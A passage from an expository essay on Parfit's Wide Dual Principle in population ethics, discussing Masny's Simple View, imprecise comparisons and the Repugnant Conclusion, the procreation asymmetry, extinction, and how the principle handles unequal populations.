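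Masny also worries that the limit protects only one of the two values. If we added that an outcome is always worse overall when its total is less than a tenth of the other's, the two limits would contradict each other. Suppose one outcome has ten people at level 100 and another has 100,000 people at level 1. Each is a hundred times better than the other in one respect, so each would have to be better overall. We therefore need a reason to protect individual goodness alone, and the principle itself doesn't supply one.

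### The Simple View

The tenfold conditions don't apply to Case Nine, where the ratios are 1.33 and 1.5. If we called such outcomes incomparable, any population of between a hundred billion and ten trillion people at level 1 would be neither better nor worse than the million people at level 1,000. Masny thinks this would leave too many realistic choices undecided, and that we would have to explain why we can weigh the two values in some cases but not in others. He prefers what he calls the Simple View, on which the outcome with the larger ratio in its favour is better, and equal ratios make the outcomes equally good.

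When everyone in a population is equally well off, the Simple View is equivalent to multiplying individual goodness by collective goodness, though Masny doesn't think the product has any moral significance of its own. If n people all live at a positive level w, individual goodness is w and collective goodness is n × w, so the view ranks populations by n × w². In Case Nine, N people at level 100 score 10,000N and 2N people at level 75 score 11,250N, so the larger population is better. At level 70, the larger population would score 9,800N and be worse.

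We can now work out how many people at level 1 it takes to match the million at level 1,000. On the total view it takes one billion. On the Simple View it takes one trillion. On the mirrored tenfold condition, ten trillion people are enough to make the larger population better. (Masny's text at one point gives one trillion as the minimum on the tenfold condition, but this is a slip, as his own example shows.)

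Masny thinks these larger numbers make the conclusion less repugnant. He also thinks it helps that the principle takes account of how good each life is, and so doesn't treat people as mere containers of well-being. The larger numbers seem unlikely to persuade Parfit, who objected that no number of such lives would be enough.

### Imprecise comparisons

The belief that Parfit says he has "started to defend" elsewhere is presumably the one in his lecture *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). He argues there that many comparisons of value are imprecise, and not because we lack information. Two things are imprecisely equally good if neither is better, yet some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a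 slightly more successful writer. Being the less successful writer would still be worse than being the more successful one. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive, though "better than" is.

Parfit uses this against what he calls the Continuum Argument. We start with a population of many excellent lives (A) and move to a much larger population whose lives are slightly less good. If this step and every later step of the same kind are improvements, we end with a vast population of lives barely worth living (Z) that is better than A. Parfit replies that the larger population at each step is at most imprecisely equally good. No chain of improvements then leads from A to Z, and Z can be worse than A.

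This would also answer Masny, since Parfit could deny that a million people at level 10 are better than a thousand at level 100. But the lecture's claim that no gain in quantity outweighs even a slight loss in quality conflicts with his last paper, from 2017, in which much greater benefits to all outweigh slightly greater benefits to each. Masny notes that the last paper never mentions imprecise equality and sets the idea aside when interpreting it. Perhaps Parfit would have reconciled the two claims by separating the quality of a life from the amount of well-being in it, as the lecture does, but he doesn't say so.

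In the lecture, Parfit also discusses an argument that he finds harder to answer. Suppose N people are at level 100. We raise them to 101 and add a million times as many people at 95, and then bring everyone to 99. Each change looks like an improvement, and by repeating them we can reach Z. Parfit accepts the first change, but answers that the levelled population is only imprecisely equal to the unequal one, because the best lives have become slightly worse. He admits that this claim isn't plausible in itself but thinks it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, which is close to the kind of reasoning he would soon call a mistake.

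Arrhenius challenges this weak point in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. Parfit at first attributed the imprecision to differences in the number of people. After Arrhenius criticised this proposal, Parfit attributed it instead to a conflict between values, such as the quality of the best things in life and the total amount of well-being. But it is hard to see which values conflict when we bring everyone to 99. The best-off lose two levels while vastly more people gain four, and the best things in those people's lives may get better too.

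Arrhenius's other objection concerns what the lives in Z are like. Parfit has in mind drab lives, with nothing bad in them and little that is good beyond muzak and potatoes. A life can also be barely worth living because sixty splendid years are followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Parfit mentions such lives, which he calls Roller-Coaster Z, but sets them aside. Arrhenius argues that we can get from excellent lives to these by adding suffering, without losing any of the best things in life, so the conflict Parfit relies on never arises. If we have to accept that enough of these lives would be better than A, we can imagine equally many drab lives, each slightly better for the person living it. That population would be better still, so we would have to accept the version of the Repugnant Conclusion that Parfit most wanted to avoid.

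A defender of the Wide Dual Principle could give an answer that Parfit's lecture doesn't. Each step towards Roller-Coaster Z gives people a greater total benefit but benefits each person less. These two values conflict whatever happens to the best things in life, and the conflict might make the comparison imprecise. This answer is weaker against the levelling argument, where the number of people stays the same and most of them gain.

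The same answer bears on an objection about the length of lives. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that if lives differ only in length, we can compare them precisely, and the population with more life in total is better. A large enough population of people who each live for one ecstatic minute would then be better than A. If we add a hundred drab years to each of these lives and scatter the ecstatic minute through them, the lives improve, and the population becomes very close to drab Z. Fanciullo considers whether a conflict between average and total well-being could make such comparisons imprecise. He thinks it could not, because thirty seconds of pain seem to him equally bad whether one person suffers them all or three people suffer ten each. But anyone who accepts Parfit's verdict about Case Seven denies the parallel claim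 about years of good life.

Stopping the Continuum Argument may not require imprecision. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out that a series of ever lower levels of wellbeing may approach a limit well above a life barely worth living. For every population, there can then be a better one that is larger and slightly worse off, even though no population at level 1, however large, is better than A.

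A formula shows that the Wide Dual Principle can work in this way. Suppose we score a population by dividing its total well-being by the number of people plus one million. If two populations have equal totals, the smaller one scores higher, and if they have the same positive level of well-being, the larger one scores higher, as the principle requires. A million people at level 1,000 score 500, while a population at level 1 always scores below 1, however large it is. So the principle doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion on its own, contrary to what Masny claims. His result also needs the mirrored tenfold condition.

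However, the same formula implies that ten billion people at level 80 are better than any number at 79. If enough extra people could always make up for a loss of one level, a finite number of steps would take us from level 1,000 to level 1. Anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping "better than" transitive therefore has to accept that some small losses cannot be made up for in this way. The formula also makes each extra life count for less as the population grows, and Parfit rejects such views because extra suffering never matters less, however many people already suffer.

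### Must a theory avoid the conclusion?

Another response is to stop trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (*Utilitas*, 2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and twenty-seven others, including Masny and Broome, argue that population ethics has paid the conclusion too much attention. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that the theory's other features may prove decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why it should carry less weight. Some think our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, while others doubt that we can say what a life worth living is before settling how to rank populations.

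Zuber and colleagues cite Parfit's admission that he had been wrong to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible, but add that he might never have agreed with them. That seems likely, since he was still looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion on the last page of his final paper.

Tännsjö (2020), one of the signatories, goes further in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*. He thinks the conclusion is true, and that it seems repugnant mainly because Parfit fills Z with muzak and potatoes. He asks us to imagine A as ten billion contented blue whales and Z as a vast number of ordinary people whose lives, with all their ups and downs, are just worth living. It is then much less obvious that A is better. Tännsjö accepts that a single excellent population that no number of poor lives could surpass would refute the conclusion,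 so the example doesn't show that the conclusion is true. But it suggests that much of our resistance comes from the loss of the best things in life, which the Wide Dual Principle doesn't mention.

If a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the main reason to add the Individual Principle to the Collective Principle is that doing so gives the answers Parfit wants in Cases Seven and Eight. Those answers are also open to doubt. In another of Tännsjö's examples, the people in A live much as the people in Z do, but for many hundreds of years, while in Z one generation follows another. Tännsjö doubts that A is obviously better. Someone who shares that doubt may also wonder whether it is better for Tom to live to eighty than for Tom and Dick each to live to forty.

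## What the principle says about adding future lives

Suppose that either N people or 2N people will exist, all at level 100. The Wide Dual Principle implies that the larger population is better, because the total benefit to people is twice as great and each person benefits just as much. Parfit calls this plausible and says little more about it. Near the start of the paper, he asks whether the existence of more people with lives worth living would be in itself better, and notes that people disagree or have no view. By the end, he is committed to answering yes, at least when the extra people are as well off as everyone else.

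### Happy lives and miserable lives

Many people think it is bad to create a miserable person but neutral to create a happy one. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson claimed that it is good to make existing people happy but morally neutral to create happy people. Parfit replies that we couldn't defensibly draw the same distinction about suffering, since creating miserable people is just as bad as making existing people miserable.

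Parfit thinks the view that all harms and benefits are comparative is fairly plausible, though mistaken. But he thinks we can't plausibly claim that harms are intrinsic and benefits are comparative. At most, he says, our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them, which is a difference of degree.

This seems a good answer to people who deny that there are existential benefits. It is less effective against someone who grants that a happy life benefits the person who lives it but denies that we have any moral reason to provide such benefits.

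One ground for denying this is what Parfit calls the No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone it has wronged. On this view, we wrong a miserable person by creating them, but we wrong no one by failing to create a happy person. Parfit grants that the claim has moral force, and connects it with T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it is disallowed by some principle that no one could reasonably reject. If people can reasonably reject only principles that are in some way worse for them, no one could object to our failing to create happy people.

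Parfit answers that such claims don't cover the whole of morality, and Scanlon agrees. We could avoid giving anyone a complaint by doing nothing. But if we create people with good lives, they will have reasons to be grateful, and Parfit thinks this matters too, even if it matters more not to give people reasons for regret.

Parfit promised to return to this objection, but his answer is incomplete, because it may be good to give people reasons for gratitude even if it isn't wrong to fail to do so. He could have appealed to Clare's case instead. If she acts wrongly by conceiving now, but does not wrong the child she has, the No Complainants Claim is false. That still wouldn't show that we have a duty to create happy people, and some writers accept the verdict about Clare while denying the duty.

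In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) distinguishes two kinds of moral reason. A requiring reason tends to make it wrong not to do something. A permitting reason can only make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. For example, you may decline to save a stranger from a falling boulder if you would lose your legs doing it. Pummer thinks the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it. So we may have children who would be mostly happy, but we don't have to.

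Suppose we can create Amy, with sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, with sixty years of happiness and no suffering, or nobody. Amy's happiness would justify creating her if the only alternative were to create nobody. It can't justify creating her rather than Bobby, who would be just as happy, so creating her is wrong.

But Clare's child need not suffer more by dying at forty, since the disease has no earlier effects. If Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty, and neither would suffer, Pummer thinks we may create either. He suspects that many of us disagree because we find it hard to imagine a life without pain, boredom or frustration. Harney (2025) objects in *The Dual Reason-Giving Force of Welfare* that this view leaves part of the Non-Identity Problem unsolved.

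Pummer has another answer for cases where both lives contain some suffering. He suggests that a person's happiness can "silence" the reason against creating that person, meaning that it weakens or removes that reason. If Amy and Bobby would each suffer for six months, Bobby's twenty extra happy years silence much of the reason against creating him. The reason against creating Amy is then stronger, so it is wrong to create her.

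Most people want this verdict, but the explanation for it is odd. If neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer, Bobby's extra happiness makes no difference to what we ought to do, yet it matters if each would stub a toe. Even then, the reason to prefer Bobby can be no stronger than the reason not to let Amy stub her toe, because his happiness can only cancel the reason against creating him. A slight inconvenience to Clare might outweigh that reason.

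Silencing can also bring back a duty to create happy people. In another of Pummer's cases, we can do nothing, press a red button that saves Fred from a broken toe and creates Amy with her six months of suffering, or press a green button that creates Bobby, who would not suffer. Pummer's principle implies that doing nothing is wrong, because the red button would help Fred, and that pressing the red button is wrong, because we could create Bobby instead. So we must press the green button, although Fred still breaks his toe and the only difference from doing nothing is that Bobby exists. Pummer finds this plausible, but mentions a revised principle that would avoid it. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discusses a similar case and argues that such a requirement conflicts with the spirit of the asymmetry. If we need not create a happy person when the only alternative is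 to create no one, it is hard to see why adding a third option should mean that we must.

Campbell also proves a more general result about theories that explain the asymmetry by our duty to avoid harm. Suppose Ella will exist alone at level −9, or she and many others will exist at level 1, or she will exist at −10 and the others at 1,000. If only the first and third options are available, these theories let us choose the first, since it harms nobody. If all three are available, they must accept one of four things:

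- We may choose the first option, in which the only life is a bad one.
- We must choose the third, which is worst for Ella.
- We may choose the second, however many others there are and however much each of them loses.
- Every option is wrong.

The Collective Principle avoids this problem, because the third option gives people by far the greatest total benefit. But it also favours the third option over the first, even though the third makes Ella's bad life worse for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist.

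*A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) can explain Clare's case even when neither child would suffer. Aaron claims that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for people but none to promote what is good for them. He counts unfulfilled potential as bad for people, and measures it by what human beings can attain rather than by what the particular person could have had. By this measure, someone who dies at thirty after a happy life suffers a greater misfortune than a different person who dies at seventy. So, on his view, we have a reason to create the longer-lived person rather than the other, but no reason to create either of them rather than nobody.

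Aaron argues that the good in a life can justify the bad without giving us a reason to create that life, just as a lamppost can hold a dog back without pulling it the other way. This is his answer to the worry that his theory might count against having children at all, since nearly every life falls short of what a human life could be.

Pummer doubts that views of this kind can justify creating people with very short lives. Suppose opening your fridge would cause a person to exist far away for one contented day, with nothing bad in it. On these views, her life would fall so far short of human potential that creating her would presumably be wrong. If we give unfulfilled potential little enough weight to avoid this implication, it does less to explain why Clare should wait.

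Pummer's view is about what we ought to do, and he makes no claim about which outcomes are better. Someone could agree with Parfit that 2N people are better than N and still agree with Pummer that we have no duty to create the extra people.

### A thousand years of life and no children

Parfit begins the paper by imagining that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the longer life, and human history ends when we die. He asks whether this would be bad and whether we would have acted wrongly.

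Pessimists answer no to both questions because they think it is wrong to inflict so much suffering on new people. Parfit thinks this view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors could prevent most human suffering. Some optimists also answer no, because they accept the strong narrow principles and the end of history would not be worse for anyone. Parfit rejects this too, because he thinks the absence of future people would probably be very much worse, given what they could achieve in the next million or billion years, here and elsewhere in our galaxy.

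He uses the Wide Principle to explain this, saying that living for a thousand years would benefit us far less than humanity's survival would benefit all the people still to come. But he gives this explanation before dividing the principle in two, and doesn't return to the case afterwards. The two halves conflict here, because survival would give people a greater total benefit, while the long lives would give each person a greater benefit.

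Suppose that ten billion people each live for a thousand years and are the last people ever to live. Alternatively, humanity continues with a steady population of ten billion, each living to eighty. If every year of life is equally good, each of the last people gets 12.5 times as much as each person in the continuing population. The last people live ten trillion years in total, which the continuing population would match in a thousand years. On the total view, then, survival is better if humanity lasts for more than a thousand years. The Simple View favours the outcome whose advantage is the larger ratio, so humanity must last for more than 12,500 years. The mirrored tenfold condition is met after 125,000 years.

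A million years easily passes all these tests, but on one version of the principle no length of time is enough. Parfit's closing suggestion, that no gain in the total could outweigh great losses in quality of life, might lead us to adopt the tenfold limit that Masny considered. Lives in one outcome are here 12.5 times better than in the other, so under that limit it would be better to end human history, however long it might have continued.

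So a belief that might save Parfit from the Repugnant Conclusion could also undermine his verdict about extinction. He could reply that a life of eighty good years is shorter than one of a thousand but no lower in quality. But the Wide Dual Principle doesn't distinguish length from quality in this way, and it counts extra years as extra benefits. He could also say that our successors would live much longer and better lives than we do, which would reduce the conflict.

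Even if survival would be better, we might not be required to choose it. Parfit says that choosing the long lives would be wrong, but the alternative would require each of us to give up 920 years. His claim (F) against Boonin doesn't settle whether we must make this sacrifice, because it applies only when some alternative is worse for nobody. He also allows that we may sometimes favour people who exist now over future people. Perhaps the stakes are great enough that we must make the sacrifice anyway, but he doesn't argue that they are.

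Parfit adds that it would be "similarly wrong to increase or ignore existential risks to the future of humanity". This claim seems easier to defend, since reducing such risks might require each of us to give up much less than nine centuries of life. But he doesn't discuss how to weigh a small reduction in the risk of extinction against guaranteed benefits to people alive now.

Pummer thinks there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of possible future people. He thinks their happiness can still make it permissible to create them even when this is somewhat worse for others. He finds it plausible that we could permissibly do something very likely to create 10²⁰ happy people even if this meant failing to save a hundred existing people. Parfit seems to think we are sometimes required to make sacrifices for future people's happiness.

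### Unequal populations

The examples so far assume that everyone within a population is equally well off, which is never true of real populations. Parfit set inequality aside as a complication "best considered elsewhere". He says that one outcome is individually better than another if it benefits each person more, and Masny takes this to mean that everyone in the first has a better life than everyone in the second. On that reading, we couldn't say that an outcome with nine people at 100 and one at 101 is individually better than an outcome with ten people at 100.

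One alternative is to compare average well-being. Masny shows what happens if we combine this with the Simple View:

| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | ten at 100 and ten at 10 | 1,100 | 55 |
| C | ten at 100 and one at −100 | 900 | about 82 |

B's total is 1.1 times A's, but A's average is 1.82 times B's, so A is better. Adding ten people with lives worth living has made things worse, although it has harmed nobody, which violates what Parfit called the Mere Addition Principle. C is also better than B, since C's average is 1.49 times B's and B's total is only 1.22 times C's. Adding one person with a terrible life would then be better than adding ten people with lives worth living, which is an example of what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

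Harney, in his chapter on Parfit's principle, thinks that the most plausible reading of its individual half involves an average. He objects that, on this reading, adding people with miserable lives can make things better if everyone already alive is even more miserable. Suppose ten people are at −100 and we add ten more at −10. The average rises from −100 to −55, while the total falls only from −1,000 to −1,100. On the Simple View this is an improvement, although nobody suffers less and ten more people have lives not worth living.

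Masny avoids averages by using a dominance test. One outcome is individually better than another if some people in it are better off than everyone in the other, and nobody in it is worse off than anyone in the other. If both outcomes contain the same number of people, one is also individually better if we can pair each person in it with someone in the other so that some are better off than their counterparts and none are worse off. Outcomes are individually equal if everyone in both is equally well off, or if they have the same distribution of well-being. Otherwise they are individually incomparable, and Masny suggests that the total alone should then decide which is better overall. He calls this the Silent Component Approach.

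This gives the right answers about A, B and C. They are individually incomparable, so B is best because it has the greatest total.

The approach also lets us compare a world containing one happy person with an empty world. The empty world has a total of zero, but Masny thinks its individual goodness is undefined, because it has no lives to assess. If that made it incomparable overall with worlds that contain people, we couldn't say that the happy person's existence is better than an empty world. We also couldn't say that an empty world is better than one in which Sam is the only person who ever lives and has fifty years of suffering.

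Masny's version does not answer Harney's objection, however, because it doesn't imply that adding miserable people makes things worse. When we add ten people at −10 to ten at −100, the newcomers are better off than everyone in the original population, and nobody in the larger population is worse off than anyone in the original. So the larger population is individually better by Masny's test, though collectively worse. Since the two populations are comparable in both respects, the total can't settle the matter alone, and we would have to weigh the two differences. But Masny admits that his test doesn't measure how much better one unequal population is individually.

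The test is also implausibly sensitive to small changes. In the thousand-year case, suppose that one of the ten billion long-lived people dies in an accident at seventy. That person is worse off than everyone in the continuing population, so the outcomes are no longer individually comparable and the total determines which is better. For survival to be better, humanity would then have to last only about a thousand years, rather than 12,500.

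A more serious problem is that Masny's definitions lead to a cycle. We can see this by comparing three outcomes:

| Outcome | People | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | one million at 1,000 | one billion |
| A-minus | one million at 1,000 and one at 1 | one billion and one |
| Z-plus | one hundred billion at 2 | two hundred billion |

A and A-minus are individually incomparable, because the extra person in A-minus is worse off than everyone in A, but nobody in A is better off than everyone in A-minus. Their ranking therefore depends on their totals, and A-minus is better by one unit. On the Simple View, A is better than Z-plus, because A is individually better by a ratio of 500 and Z-plus is collectively better by a ratio of only 200. But Z-plus is better than A-minus, because the person at level 1 in A-minus is worse off than everyone in Z-plus, which makes these outcomes individually incomparable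 too, and Z-plus has a far greater total. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others.

Masny says that his version avoids cycles. He shows that they can arise when a theory has three components and each can leave outcomes incomparable. His version has only two components, and one of them, the total, always allows a comparison. That rules out cycles like the one in his example, where only one component applies to each pair of outcomes, but not this one, where the total decides two of the comparisons and is outweighed in the third. He discusses A-minus and Z-plus, but only to concede that his view loses some of its advantage over the total view when populations are unequal.

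Replacing the Simple View with the tenfold condition would not help. If Z-plus contained twenty billion people, A would be individually better by a ratio of 500, and Z-plus would be collectively better by a ratio of 40. A would therefore still be better than Z-plus, and the other two comparisons would not change.

Masny rejected a limit on how much worse the lives could be because it conflicted with transitivity, so he can't easily accept this cycle. He could avoid it by treating outcomes that are individually incomparable as incomparable overall. But then we couldn't rank most real populations, or say that a happy life is better than an empty world. Using averages with the Simple View would also avoid the cycle, because we could rank populations by multiplying the average by the total, but it would bring back the Sadistic Conclusion.
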